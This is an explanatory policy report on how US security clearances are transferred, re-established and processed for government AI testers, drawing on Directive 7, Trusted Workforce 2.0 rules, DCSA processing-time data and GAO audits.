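Under Directive 7, this administrative ending does not count as a denial, revocation or suspension. A tester who resigned in good standing can therefore come back without explaining an adverse decision or waiting out the one-year period. Returning may be harder for someone who leaves during a dispute. If her agency had already suspended her eligibility, later employers have a reason not to accept it. Agencies must also flag unresolved issues in the databases, so an allegation that nobody finished investigating could delay her return years later.

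As a condition of access, she agreed that government investigators could obtain her financial records, credit reports and foreign travel records for three years after her access ended. They can do this only for particular reasons, such as credible signs that she is passing secrets to a foreign power or has unexplained wealth. These powers are for counterintelligence and do not keep her clearance up to date.

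Continuous vetting could do that, but former staff ordinarily drop out of it. ClearanceJobs reported that the 2017 amendments to Executive Order 13467 apply it to "covered individuals". Directive 7 defines these mainly as people who work, or are seeking to work, for the government or on its behalf. A tester who moves straight to a cleared contractor can therefore stay enrolled.

The end of continuous vetting also begins the break in service that matters for her return. ClearanceJobs Blog's *New Vetting Scenarios Designed to Speed Up On-Boarding* describes a break in service as time during which a person is no longer under continuous vetting. By that definition, three years at a university without cleared work counts as a 36-month break, whereas the same time at a cleared contractor doesn't count as a break.

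### The 24-month and five-year limits

Directive 7 limits the age of an investigation but not the length of an absence. The 24-month limit on absences comes from older investigation rules, which required a full new investigation for anyone who had been away longer, even if the previous one was only a few years old. OPM, the government's personnel office, used the same period in older guidance on suitability for federal jobs. According to a regulation quoted by the National Security Law Firm, after a shorter absence the agency reviewed the person's record and ordered a reinvestigation only if it found reason to doubt that she still met the standards.

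The new limits come from the Federal Personnel Vetting Investigative Standards, which the Director of National Intelligence and OPM issued in May 2022. The standards are part of Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of federal vetting that began in 2018. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025) lists the five situations the reform covers: a new hire, continued vetting of current staff, a move to a job that needs a higher investigative tier, a transfer between agencies, and a return after a break in service, which officials call "re-establishment of trust".

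Former officials cannot easily look up the exact terms. The government's *Personnel Vetting Policy Index*, whose latest policy entry dates from July 2022, lists the standards as "to be posted soon". According to GAO's December 2025 audit, people who have been away from government for more than five years need initial vetting again, as new hires do. ClearanceJobs Blog divides shorter absences at 36 months. Someone who has been away for less time than that fills out a new questionnaire and gives her fingerprints, and her agency can reinstate her without a new investigation if nothing worrying turns up. For absences between 36 months and five years, DCSA also runs selected checks, but not a full investigation. The 36-month line comes from this trade publication alone, so it is less certain than the five-year limit.

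In late 2026, whether the new standards applied depended on which organisation did the investigation. The Performance Accountability Council reports that in April the FBI became the first investigating agency approved to use them. A second agency had followed by the time the council published its report on the spring quarter. The council expected other early adopters to change over by the end of September 2026, and the rest by September 2027.

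DCSA investigates for most departments, so its timing matters most here. According to ClearanceJobs Blog, the new return rules will take effect once DCSA has moved to three investigative tiers. DCSA expected its computer system to be ready for this by fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. A former tester returning to CAISSI in late 2026 should therefore have expected the 24-month limit to apply. Someone returning to the FBI might already have benefited from the longer limit, but this is uncertain because investigators can adopt the new tiers before agencies start using the new return rules. The *TW 2.0 Implementation Strategy* (2022) lists the two changes as separate actions.

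An agency can re-establish trust quickly only if it can look up what the person's last investigation covered and when her vetting stopped. The Performance Accountability Council planned to add re-establishment of trust to the government's central records repository in September 2026. The council expected to spend the rest of the year fixing problems, because the repository combines so much data from older systems.

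### Three returns in February 2029

The new president takes office on January 20, 2029. Suppose three former testers return to CAISSI in February. Each held final Top Secret eligibility, has done no cleared work since leaving, and has nothing new in her background that would concern an adjudicator.

| Left government | Time away | Under the 24-month limit | Under the new standards |
|---|---|---|---|
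| February 2025 | 48 months | Full new investigation | New questionnaire and selected checks by DCSA |
| April 2026 | 34 months | Full new investigation | New questionnaire and fingerprints |
| June 2028 | 8 months | Review of her record, with a new investigation only if doubts arise | New questionnaire and fingerprints |

The change matters most to the tester who left in April 2026. Under the old limit, she would wait for a full investigation, like a new recruit. Under the new standards, her agency could reinstate her after reviewing a form and her fingerprints. The tester who left in February 2025 also avoids a full investigation, but she has to wait for DCSA to run its checks. The old and new rules lead to much the same result for the tester who leaves in June 2028.

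Small delays can change these results. The tester who left in April 2026 will have been gone for 36 months in April 2029, so if CAISSI takes until that summer to make her an offer, DCSA will have to run selected checks on her as well. The tester who left in February 2025 will have been gone for five years in February 2030, so she would have to start the clearance process over if the new administration spent its first year deciding what to do about AI testing.

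The new standards should apply to all three. DCSA's deadline falls more than a year before they return, so the old limit would matter only if DCSA missed that deadline by about 16 months. A delay that long is possible. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025), the Defense Department announced in late 2023 that it could not deliver the reform's main computer system as planned, and drew up a new schedule the following year. GAO found that delays to this system had held up the move from five tiers to three.

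Some testers' last investigations could also be older than Directive 7's seven-year limit. A tester first investigated in 2024, when the office signed its first agreements with developers, would be within the limit in February 2029, with an investigation about five years old. A colleague who joined from an intelligence agency with an investigation from 2020 would be over it, even if she had left only eight months earlier.

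Such cases will become more common. Directive 7 dates from 2018, before DCSA ended periodic reinvestigations, so a tester who has worked in government continuously since 2020 may have had no investigation since that year. Agencies must record enrolment in continuous vetting so that other agencies can take it into account, which partly solves the problem for people who move directly between agencies. It is less clear how this helps someone who has left continuous vetting. The Director of National Intelligence can change the seven-year rule, and Directive 7 lets agencies accept older investigations case by case. An agency might therefore still accept a returning tester's older investigation, but her security office would have to decide to make the effort.

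Re-establishing trust restores only the general clearance, so all three would still need separate approval for SCI, and a polygraph if the agency requires one.

### The Energy Department's Q and L clearances

NNSA's weapons specialists hold Energy Department clearances, which the department calls "access authorizations". Its regulations set out how it resolves doubts about whether someone should have one. The department revised them, effective January 2018, to use the current national eligibility standards. An Energy adjudicator therefore judges a physicist's debts or foreign contacts by the same standards that Commerce would use for a software engineer.

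Directive 7 also covers nuclear weapons information, which the law calls "Restricted Data". The Energy Department must therefore accept other agencies' investigations and decisions, and they must accept its decisions, with the same exceptions as for any other agency. Q and Top Secret clearances both require a High Tier investigation, so a physicist with a Q clearance should not need a second full investigation to work on Top Secret material at CAISSI. Moving from Top Secret to Q may be harder, because the Bond Amendment's disqualifications apply to Restricted Data but not to ordinary Top Secret information. The Energy Department might not accept the clearance of an engineer who held Top Secret despite one of these disqualifications.

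The 2022 standards set the investigations for Q and L, so their five-year limit should eventually apply to people returning to NNSA too. In February 2029, a weapons specialist who left in April 2026 would then be in the same position as the tester who left CAISSI the same month. This would help a government that wanted experienced weapons specialists back for nuclear tests of AI models.

### Starting before the process is complete

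ODNI's *Temporary Eligibility* (2020), also called Directive 8, sets the policy on interim clearances, officially known as temporary eligibility. It covers temporary access, temporary access to a higher level, one-time access and temporary eligibility for sensitive jobs. An agency can grant any of these only when it is in the national security interest.

Older regulations set few conditions for temporary access. They remain in print, although Directive 8 replaced the 1997 standards on the subject. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary eligibility for access at the top secret levels* (1998), a person with a favourable investigation that fell short of the Top Secret or Q standard could start at that level temporarily once she had completed Standard Form 86, an adjudicator had reviewed it favourably and her agency had requested a faster full investigation. According to the Code of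 Federal Regulations' *Temporary eligibility for access*, her access could last until the process was complete, but the agency could withdraw it at any time if unfavourable information came up.

For AI testing, the main weakness of temporary eligibility is that other agencies do not have to accept it. The 1995 order requires an agency to tell others when a person's clearance is only temporary, and Directive 7 lets them refuse to recognise it. If Commerce gives a new engineer an interim clearance to start on a classified cyber test that relies on NSA files, NSA can deny her access to those files until she has her full clearance. An interim clearance is most useful to people who work with their own agency's classified information, and CAISI has little of its own.

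The 1995 order allows an agency to give a person who already has a clearance access to material at a higher level for up to 180 days, to meet an urgent need that the agency does not expect to recur. The agency must identify the specific information in writing, and if the information belongs to another agency, that agency must agree. A CAISSI engineer with a Secret clearance could use this rule to read a Top Secret report on a dangerous flaw in one model, but not to test every new model, because that need would recur.

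One-time access is even narrower. USALearning, a federal training site, describes it as access one level above a government employee's current eligibility, typically for a short project, a training course or a visit. After it ends, the employee must wait 365 days before getting it again.

Temporary access to SCI is also harder to get. Intelligence community policy has limited it to national emergencies, hostilities involving US personnel, and exceptional circumstances in which official work cannot wait, and it can last at most one year. A new administration could argue that a dangerous AI model is an exceptional circumstance, but the intelligence agencies would decide whether to agree.

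A preliminary determination, by contrast, allows only unclassified work. Official documents do not always distinguish it from an interim clearance. GAO's 2025 survey of contractors used "preliminary determination, or interim clearance" as if the two were the same, so a faster average for preliminary determinations may not mean people get classified access sooner.

### Clearances for an incoming president's team

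A new administration can begin some of this work before it takes office. Under the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, each major party's presidential candidate may request clearances for future members of the transition team before the election. The government should finish the necessary investigations and decisions, as far as practicable, by the day after the election, which in 2028 is November 8.

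The request can cover only people who will need classified information for their transition work. A campaign could name a few former AI testers to review the classified programme under Executive Order 14409, and they could start reading NSA's files soon after their candidate won. If they later joined CAISSI, Directive 7 would require Commerce to accept their eligibility, provided it was at the right level, it was not temporary or limited, and no other exception applied. They would then be ready to work on classified tests in the administration's first weeks.

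The 2004 law also encourages a president-elect to submit the names of candidates for senior national security posts, down to undersecretary, as soon as possible after the election. This could help a new administration put someone in charge of rebuilding the programme, but it does not cover the engineers and scientists who would run the tests. Unless they have a role on the transition team, CAISSI would have to offer them jobs and sponsor them for clearances in the usual way.

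## How long a first clearance takes

A first Top Secret clearance takes five to eight months, according to official averages from 2026. The five-month average covers the whole federal government but leaves out the slowest tenth of cases. The eight-month average covers only contractors' staff and counts every case. An AI engineer who has lived abroad or has close family there may have to wait about a year, and any SCI approval or polygraph could add to that.

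### What the averages measure

DCSA reports contractors' waiting times to the National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC), where officials meet companies that do classified work. DCSA's latest average for a first Top Secret clearance is 243 days, according to ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with clearances. Starting the case took 20 days, the investigation 97 and adjudication 126. A Secret clearance took 197 days, only 46 fewer, with 21 to start the case, 59 to investigate and 117 to adjudicate.

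For contractors, adjudication now takes longer than investigation, partly because DCSA finished so many backlogged investigations that cases piled up awaiting adjudication. In March 2026 the adjudication backlog was about 3,000 Top Secret cases and 9,000 Secret cases, according to the committee's minutes, NISPPAC (2026). Backlogs also distort average times, because a case counts only once it is finished. An agency that clears its oldest cases will report longer times for a while, even if new applicants are moving faster.

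The Performance Accountability Council publishes an average processing time for national security positions across the executive branch. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* measures this from when an agency begins collecting an applicant's information to when the decision appears in a government database. For high-risk positions, which include those that need Top Secret, SCI or Q, the average fell from 220 days in July to September 2025 to 148 days in January to March 2026. For moderate-risk positions, which include those that need Secret or L, it fell from 109 days to 85. Both averages were still about twice the council's targets of 75 and 40 days.

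Most of the improvement probably came from faster investigations. The Performance Accountability Council broke the 220 days down into 12 to start the case, 168 to investigate and 40 to adjudicate. DCSA has since cut its investigation times for high-risk positions by more than half.

Government-wide adjudication took 40 days in that breakdown, compared with 126 in the latest contractor figures. The two sets of figures cover different periods, count cases differently and include different people. William Henderson, a retired clearance investigator who writes for ClearanceJobs, points out that the government-wide average includes a very large number of military recruits. Many recruits are young and have few past jobs and addresses to check, so they probably bring the average down. A machine learning researcher in her thirties, with several past employers and a doctorate from a foreign university,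 has more history to check.

An engineer joining CAISI would be a civilian federal employee, so neither average exactly fits her. Henderson expects Defense Department civilians and contractors to wait about equally long, which suggests that the contractor average is the better guide to how long her investigation would take. Her adjudication could be faster or slower, because Commerce would ordinarily decide her case and it would not join DCSA's backlog.

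The shortest official times are for preliminary determinations, which let people start unclassified work. In April to June 2026, these took 24 days for high-risk positions and 11 for moderate-risk ones. The council estimates that about 80% of people being vetted can start their jobs before the final decision. It argues that most people's experience is therefore much faster than the end-to-end average suggests, but this is true only for people whose jobs are mostly unclassified.

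The data on preliminary determinations are also limited. Only about half of agencies responded to the council's most recent request for these data, and they do not all measure the time the same way. *DCSA Processing Times*, a recruiting guide on a job board's blog, finds no published number of days for contractors' interim clearances.

| Measure | Latest average for Top Secret or high-risk positions | Cases counted |
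|---|---|---|
| Whole process, contractors | 243 days | All |
| Whole process, government-wide | 148 days | Fastest 90% |
| DCSA investigation only | 82 days | All |
| DCSA investigation only | 67 days | Fastest 90% |
| Preliminary determination | 24 days | Those that agencies reported |

### How the slowest cases drop out of an average

In 2004 Congress established the practice of judging agencies by the fastest 90% of their cases. Suppose CAISSI hires ten engineers, and their clearances take 90, 100, 110, 120, 130, 140, 150, 160, 200 and 400 days. The average for all ten is 160 days, but the average for the fastest nine is about 133, which leaves out the engineer who waited more than a year. If she is the only one who understands both biology and language models, the team may be unable to run its most important test until she is cleared.

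In its report for April to June 2026, the council began averaging all cases instead of only the fastest 90%. This gives a more accurate picture, but it produces higher averages, which makes the new figures look worse beside the old ones. For high-risk investigations, the council published both versions. Between January to March and April to June, the average for the fastest 90% fell by 23 days, from 90 to 67, and the average for all cases fell by 26 days, from 108 to 82. Comparing the old figure for the first period (90 days) with the new figure for the second (82 days) would show an improvement of only eight days.

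DCSA has made the same change in its contractor figures, but it has not reported any period both ways. For October to December 2025, it reported 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret, counting only the fastest 90% of cases, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). The latest figures of 243 and 197 days cover all cases, so they don't show whether contractors' waits have grown or shrunk since late 2025. The government-wide average of 148 days still uses the old method, and it will rise when the council switches to the new one, even if no applicant waits longer.

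The two versions of the investigation figures make it possible to estimate how long the slowest cases took. If the fastest 90% averaged 67 days and all cases averaged 82, the average *x* for the slowest tenth follows from a simple equation:

0.9 × 67 + 0.1 × *x* = 82

This gives about 217 days, more than three times the average for everyone else. The same calculation for January to March gives 270 days. Because the published figures are rounded, each result could be off by about ten days. Both results are averages, so some investigations must have taken longer, and none of these people had reached adjudication yet.

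### Where the official documents disagree

For April to June 2026, the council published a main report and a supplement that continues its older statistics, and the two give different figures.

| April to June 2026 | Main report | Supplement |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk investigations, fastest 90% | 67 days | 60 days |
| Moderate-risk investigations, fastest 90% | 49 days | 40 days |
| Target for high-risk investigations, fastest 90% | 80 days | 60 days |
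| DCSA cases waiting | 121,000 | Over 152,000 |

According to the supplement's figures, DCSA only just met its target for high-risk investigations, although the main report suggests that it beat the target by 13 days.

The Performance Accountability Council does not explain the differences, but they may arise because some averages cover only the end of a quarter. Its previous report announced the fastest investigations in more than a decade, with an average of 57 days for Top Secret cases "by the end of the quarter". Three months later, the council gave the average for the same quarter as 90 days. The 57-day figure may describe only the final weeks, when DCSA was working fastest, and the 90-day figure the whole quarter. The supplement's 60 days could be an end-of-quarter figure too. An applicant whose investigation finished in January 2026 probably waited much longer than the announced 57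 days.

The difference of about 31,000 waiting cases is harder to explain. In the supplement, the council attributes the growth partly to continuous vetting, which now raises so many alerts about clearance holders that DCSA has to investigate more of them. These follow-up cases rose from 9,000 to 27,000 during the quarter. Even if the main report had left out all 27,000, that would not account for the whole difference, and the council also mentions them in that report as a cause of growth.

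The documents agree that the number of waiting cases is rising. The supplement gives a low point of 98,000 in January 2026, and the council attributes part of the increase since then to requests from the military and other agencies. It warns that investigations could slow again in the coming quarters. New applicants compete for investigators' time with people who are already cleared, and a government that recruits testers during a military hiring surge will probably wait longer for them.

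### GAO's audit of the data

Older figures have a more serious problem. In December 2025 GAO published an audit of the clearance data that ODNI had collected for April to June 2024. GAO selected seven agencies: DCSA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, both part of the Defense Department; the Energy and Treasury Departments; and the US Agency for International Development, the General Services Administration and the National Capital Planning Commission. Where it could, GAO recalculated the agencies' statistics from individual case records and compared the results with those ODNI was using.

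Of the 305 statistics GAO examined, 118 were inaccurate and another 73 were missing or incomplete. Some errors were large. The Treasury reported starting 51 Top Secret investigations of government staff when its records showed six. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency reported 839 Top Secret decisions for contractors when its records showed 142, partly because it wrongly included continuous vetting cases.

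GAO found that 36 of the 42 statistics on processing times (86%) were wrong. Thirty of them were wrong because of how DCSA excluded the slowest tenth of cases. ODNI's instructions were to remove the tenth of cases that took longest from start to finish and use the remaining cases to calculate the average for every stage. DCSA instead removed the slowest tenth separately at each stage, so the averages for investigations and adjudications described different groups of people.

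Suppose that nine of the ten engineers, including the one who waited 400 days, each got through the initiation stage in 10 days. The tenth made mistakes on her form and took 60 days, but the rest of her case went quickly. ODNI's method drops the 400-day case and keeps hers, so the average for initiation is about 16 days. DCSA would have removed her from the initiation figures and reported an average of 10 days.

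DCSA's method always discards the largest numbers, so it can make a stage look shorter than it should, but never longer. GAO found that the General Services Administration's average should have been 36 days for initiation, not ODNI's 28, and 14 days for adjudication, not 8. Nearly half of the 30 affected statistics were wrong by 20% or more. The Defense Department also appeared to have met a target for contractors that it had missed.

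DCSA had used this method since fiscal year 2020, and it affected the timeliness figures for 95% of clearances completed across the government. Congress and the public therefore saw understated waiting times for about five years. DCSA told GAO that it had corrected the method starting in October 2024, so the 2025 and 2026 averages should not contain this error.

Those averages could still have other faults. GAO found that ODNI had no proper process for checking the data agencies submit, and most of the agencies said ODNI had never given them feedback on it. GAO could check whether the statistics matched the agencies' own records, but not whether those records were right. It did not choose the seven agencies as a representative sample, and Commerce was not among them. The council has said that ODNI will act on the findings, but the conflicting documents from 2026 suggest that the numbers should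 still be treated with caution.

GAO also found that official processing times left out the time applicants spent on their forms. According to ODNI officials, the count began when an applicant submitted her form, so it excluded the 3 to 10 days she typically spent filling it in. It also excluded the 2 to 5 days she needed to correct the form if the agency sent it back. Applicants could therefore wait up to 15 days longer than the data showed. DCSA found errors in 5% of forms, and the Agency for International Development found them in 50%. ODNI planned to include the time spent completing and correcting forms in a new measure from fiscal year 2026.

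### Energy Department clearances

New specialists would need Q clearances to repeat NNSA's nuclear tests of AI models. The Energy Department's published clearance times are shorter than the government-wide ones. A first Q clearance took 105 days in January to March 2022, according to ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Secret Clearance Processing Times Hit Lowest Number This Year* (2022). ClearanceJobs reported that it took 109 days a year later and that times stayed stable throughout fiscal year 2024. For L, the Secret equivalent, the average was 96 days in early 2025.

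These figures probably understate how long the Energy Department took. They generally count only the fastest 90% of cases, and most come from years when DCSA miscalculated the averages. GAO named the Energy Department among the agencies whose statistics the error affected. If the department's totals are the sum of the averages for each stage, the 105-day and 109-day figures are too low, but nobody has published corrected versions.

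The Energy Department has also been far slower. ClearanceJobs (2018) reported in March of that year that a Q clearance took 385 days, including 344 for the investigation. Like most agencies, the department relied on a central investigation bureau, which had a severe backlog. The later calculation error could explain only part of the fall from 385 days to 105. A physicist who applied in 2018 could have waited more than three times as long as one who applied in 2022, for reasons unrelated to her own history.

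Reinvestigations at the Q level took 239 days in early 2025, according to ClearanceJobs' *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025). That figure also gives some indication of how long difficult first applications take. The Energy Department told NISPPAC in March 2026 that it no longer reinvestigates people on a fixed schedule, only when continuous vetting turns up something it needs to look into. If that was already true in early 2025, 239 days is roughly how long the department takes to resolve a doubt about someone it already knows.

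### SCI approval and polygraphs

The official averages count only the time until an adjudicator decides that a person is eligible, so they leave out the time needed for SCI approval. They also don't show how much longer the wait is when an agency requires a polygraph.

Contractors regard SCI approval as a serious bottleneck. At the March 2026 meeting of NISPPAC, their representatives complained that for more than a year the military departments had made no progress on fixing the nomination process or letting companies do more of the final briefing. A Defense Department official replied that an Air Force pilot had cut processing times by 60% to 80% and recovered about $100 million a year in work that companies could not otherwise have billed. The minutes do not give the original waiting time, so the percentage cannot be converted into days, but companies are unlikely to have been losing that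 much if their staff were waiting only a few days.

The intelligence agencies' own records may not reliably show how long a first clearance takes either. In November 2023 the intelligence community's inspector general reviewed seven of the community's organisations and found that several did not accurately record or report how long their clearances took, according to GAO. This matters more now that NSA has a leading role in classified cyber testing.

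Contractors who want to help with testing may also have to wait for the government to accredit a secure facility, which their representatives told NISPPAC was taking 12 to 18 months. If a company had to build its own secure room, its engineers might get clearances long before they had anywhere to use them.

### AI specialists with foreign ties

Many AI researchers have studied or worked abroad, have relatives there, or write papers with colleagues in other countries. Henderson lists foreign involvement among the issues that can make a case take "dramatically longer" than average, along with debts, criminal conduct and drug or alcohol abuse. Neither DCSA nor the council publishes separate times for such cases. DCSA also does not publish the spread of waiting times, which would at least show how common very long waits are.

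The published averages still give a rough range. Suppose an engineer submits her form on February 1, 2029, shortly after a new president takes office, and waiting times match the latest figures.

| Assumption | Days | Top Secret eligibility |
|---|---|---|
| Government-wide average, fastest 90% | 148 | Late June 2029 |
| Contractor average, all cases | 243 | Early October 2029 |
| Slow investigation (217 days), with government-wide times for the other stages | 269 | Late October 2029 |
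| Slow investigation (217 days), with contractor times for the other stages | 363 | Late January 2030 |

If an AI specialist spent a year in Canada or Britain and investigators can easily confirm what she did there, her clearance might take no longer than an ordinary one. If she has parents in China and many foreign co-authors, her investigation is more likely to fall in the slowest tenth. A reasonable range for a specialist with foreign ties is therefore five months to a year, and a manager planning a testing team would be wise to allow nine to twelve months. SCI approval and any polygraph could extend the process past a year.

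The upper part of the range assumes that applicants with foreign ties take as long as the slowest tenth, which also includes people with debts, criminal records or very complicated histories. Some applicants with foreign ties will be much quicker. Others will be slower, because the table uses only average adjudication times and a difficult investigation often leads to a difficult adjudication. The estimate also combines figures from different groups and quarters.

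An applicant is more likely to be delayed than refused. The director of the Defense Department's hearings and appeals office told NISPPAC that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end in a favourable decision. Applicants with close foreign ties may be approved less often, and the figure may not include people who gave up while waiting. The council acknowledges that many qualified candidates have chosen not to work for the government because of the vetting process. Someone with an offer from an AI company has more reason than most to make that choice.

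The wait in 2029 will also depend on how many other cases DCSA has. The government-wide average for high-risk positions fell by 72 days in six months, but the Energy Department's experience in 2018 shows that times can also rise sharply. If the backlog keeps growing as it is now, a new administration could face longer delays than any in the table, even for engineers who have never lived abroad.

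## How transfers and returns work in practice

A tester who moves straight from one cleared job to another should wait days rather than the months a first-time applicant waits. The only official figure comes from the Performance Accountability Council, which reports that accepting the clearance of someone who changes organisations within the Defense Department takes up to two days. That figure covers people under current vetting whose new job needs the same level of clearance or a lower one, but not an engineer who moves from Commerce to NSA or the Energy Department.

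Transfers inside the Defense Department are also the easiest kind. DCSA makes most of the department's clearance decisions, so it is usually accepting one of its own. An agency with its own adjudicators has more reason to hesitate before accepting another agency's decision. The council plans to extend the measure to the whole executive branch once the new vetting system, National Background Investigation Services, can collect the data. Even then, the figures may leave out NSA, because ODNI officials told GAO that the intelligence agencies do not plan to use that system.

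### GAO's review of transfers

In January 2024 GAO published a study of whether agencies honour each other's clearances. It examined data that five agencies had sent to ODNI: DCSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Agency for International Development and the Department of Veterans Affairs. It also surveyed 31 agencies, all of which responded, and 600 contractors, 293 of which responded.

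GAO concluded that ODNI's data could not show how often agencies accepted clearances or how long they took to do so. DCSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had not reported the cases in which they found someone ineligible for a transfer, or their reasons. DCSA officials said their computer system could not record this information. Any refusal rate calculated from these data would probably be too low.

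ODNI did not know which agencies should be reporting clearance data. A 2019 memorandum mentioned more than 115 agencies, but only about 90 sent any data over three years. If an agency left the transfer section blank, ODNI assumed it had handled no transfers, although some agencies may have overlooked the section. ODNI first gave GAO transfer data from 16 agencies for fiscal year 2019, and ten months later provided data from 43.

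A later GAO audit of clearance data for April to June 2024 found that the problem persisted. Three of the six agencies it checked had incomplete counts of transfer decisions. The Treasury had submitted no transfer data for the quarter, although its officials said it had handled some cases.

### Why agencies delay or refuse

GAO's survey of 31 agencies gives a better idea of why transfers go wrong than of how often they do. Seventeen agencies said distrust of another agency's vetting affected their decisions at least occasionally, but 12 of them said this happened rarely, so distrust may hold up few cases overall.

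Agencies' reluctance to accept each other's clearances could matter more for intelligence work. One agency distrusted others because some of them grant Top Secret clearances with SCI access without requiring a polygraph result of "no significant response", meaning the examiner saw no significant physical reaction to the relevant questions. Another said it might require an additional polygraph or an updated interview before accepting a clearance. ODNI officials said that some agencies repeat investigations or adjudications before accepting one, which is inconsistent with Directive 7.

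More agencies complained about poor records. Twenty-eight said the vetting databases sometimes lacked information they needed, and 22 called incomplete and inaccurate records their most significant challenge. Civilian agencies mainly use the Central Verification System, the Defense Department has its own database, and the intelligence agencies use Scattered Castles. Information in one database does not always reach the others. Six agencies said intelligence agencies do not enter polygraph information in Scattered Castles, so a new employer may not know that someone has already taken the test.

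Officials can open the Scattered Castles database only inside a secure facility. Two of the 31 agencies had no access to the database, which delayed or prevented transfers. ODNI has since suggested that such agencies ask their investigators to check it for them, according to GAO's follow-up.

A security officer who finds a gap in someone's record may call that person's previous agency. Thirty of the 31 agencies told GAO they sometimes contacted other agencies. But in July 2023 a senior ODNI official said such calls are not part of the process, and in September 2024 ODNI repeated that agencies do not need to communicate with each other to decide on a transfer. GAO has asked ODNI to clarify the rule. The uncertainty may help explain why 23 of 30 agencies said others were sometimes slow to provide information, and 17 said others sometimes declined to provide it.

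Of the 109 contractors with recent experience of transfers, 66 were satisfied with the process. They disliked not being kept informed, and 40 of the 48 who answered a question about delays said that agencies rarely or never told them what was happening.

### The wider survey of agencies and contractors

GAO surveyed a larger group in 2024 about the effects of the Trusted Workforce 2.0 reform. All 45 departments and agencies replied, including Commerce, Energy and NSA, and so did 48% of the 626 contractors. GAO asked agencies whether the reform had changed the efficiency and speed of each type of vetting decision, the quality of the information behind it, and their ability to reduce risk. It asked contractors a similar but shorter set of questions. The answers about speed were:

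| Effect on speed | Transfers | Returns after a break |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies reporting faster decisions | 18 of 30 | 11 of 25 |
| Agencies reporting no change | 8 | 7 |
| Agencies reporting slower decisions | 3 | 3 |
| Agencies with no basis to judge | 1 | 4 |
| Contractors reporting faster results | About 15% | About 14% |
| Contractors with no basis to judge | About 68% | About 68% |

These answers describe change, so they do not show how long anyone waits. An agency that cut its transfers from six months to five could report an improvement and still be far slower than one that reported no change because it had always taken two days. Most contractors could not judge whether anything had changed.

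Some agencies credited continuous vetting for the faster transfers. If automated checks have been running on a tester up to the day she moves, her new agency has less reason to look into her past again. The information available for transfers has improved less than their speed. Of the 30 agencies, 13 said the information was better, 13 saw no change and four said it was worse. One contractor complained that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies apply continuous vetting inconsistently. As a result, the company could not tell from the Defense Department's database whether a candidate would get a higher clearance.

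The survey covers experience up to September 2024, before any investigating agency had approval to use the new standards, so it cannot show whether the five-year limit has made returns faster.

### Unresolved continuous-vetting alerts

Continuous vetting can also stop a transfer. If the automated checks turn up an arrest or a large debt, someone has to investigate and decide whether it matters. Contractors complained to DCSA in 2026 that an open issue can halt a person's move to a new contract or programme, according to ClearanceJobs. Some of these people kept working in trusted positions while they waited.

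The contractors said they had no reliable timeline for resolving such issues and no agreement committing the government to one. DCSA acknowledged that it can have trouble reaching people who have changed employers or left trusted positions. The contractors suggested involving the company's security officer earlier, since the officer usually has current contact details and knows when a move is urgent. DCSA officials said they would pass on the suggestion and work on better measures.

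More people may now run into this problem, because the number of alert cases awaiting investigation tripled in the spring quarter of 2026. Past figures are little help in estimating the wait, because GAO found that six agencies' average times for resolving alerts were either inaccurate (two agencies) or incomplete (four). A long wait could be a particular problem for tests under Executive Order 14409, in which the government has a model for at most 30 days. A tester whose alert takes six weeks to resolve could miss the whole test.

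### A move from Commerce to NSA

Suppose a CAISI engineer has Top Secret eligibility from Commerce, based on a recent DCSA investigation, but has no SCI access and has never taken a polygraph. NSA offers her a job testing the hacking abilities of new models.

NSA's security staff first look for her in the Scattered Castles database. It includes people from agencies outside the intelligence community, but her record may be missing or incomplete. If so, NSA has to request her file. If the request goes first to Commerce and then to DCSA, each has ten business days to respond under Directive 7, and NSA has another five to make its decision. This stage could take five weeks even if everyone meets the deadlines.

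NSA can conduct its own investigations, but it should normally accept DCSA's. People joining NSA generally need a polygraph, so they then have to wait for an appointment, and perhaps for further questioning if the result is unclear.

NSA must also decide whether she is fit for the job. ODNI officials told GAO that agencies often make this decision separately from the clearance decision and by different standards, so she could pass one and fail the other. The Central Verification System cannot record both results at once, and agencies tend to enter only the clearance, so a new employer may have to ask the old one for the missing records. DCSA has built a fix into the new vetting system, but it will not help NSA if the intelligence agencies do not use that system.

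Finally, she needs SCI approval for the material she will use. She can keep her job and clearance at CAISI until the process is finished, so the delay harms NSA's testing more than it harms her.

### A move from Commerce to a weapons laboratory

The same engineer might instead join an Energy Department weapons laboratory to test what models know about warhead design. Contractors run these laboratories, so her new employer would ask the department to give her a Q clearance. The department's staff would look her up in the Central Verification System, where Commerce should have recorded its decision. Unless an exception applied, they would have five business days to accept that decision without a new investigation.

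This move is likely to be faster than the one to NSA. If her records are complete and the job needs only a Q clearance, she could start classified work within weeks. For laboratory jobs that also involve intelligence on foreign weapons programmes, she would need SCI approval and perhaps a polygraph. If the department refused to accept Commerce's decision, she would be in much the same position as a first applicant.

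| Step | NSA | Weapons laboratory | Deadline under Directive 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting missing records | If needed | If needed | Ten business days for each organisation asked |
| Accepting the existing clearance | As Top Secret | As Q | Five business days |
| Deciding on fitness for the job | Yes | Yes | None |
| Polygraph | Generally | For some jobs | None |
| SCI approval | Yes | For some jobs | None |

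Neither NSA nor the Energy Department appears to publish how long incoming transfers take. The only firm numbers are therefore the deadlines, which do not cover the steps most likely to cause a long delay.

### People returning from outside government

Even less is known about testers who leave government and later return. The Performance Accountability Council's transfer measure excludes them because it covers only people who are currently vetted. The council publishes figures on first clearances, transfers and continuous vetting, but apparently none on how long returns take. None of the eight types of data in GAO's audit was specifically about returns either.

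The reform treats returns as a separate process. Government Executive (2024) reported that the council had grouped its milestones by vetting scenario, including the re-establishment of trust. A milestone can show whether an agency has put the new rules in place, but a returning tester also needs to know how many days the process will take.

Returners are probably hidden in other statistics. If a tester needs a full new investigation because of the 24-month limit, her agency may count her as a first-time applicant. A tester who comes back after eight months may be counted as a transfer or not counted at all. The new rules will worsen this problem because more people will return through a process that is neither a transfer nor a first clearance.

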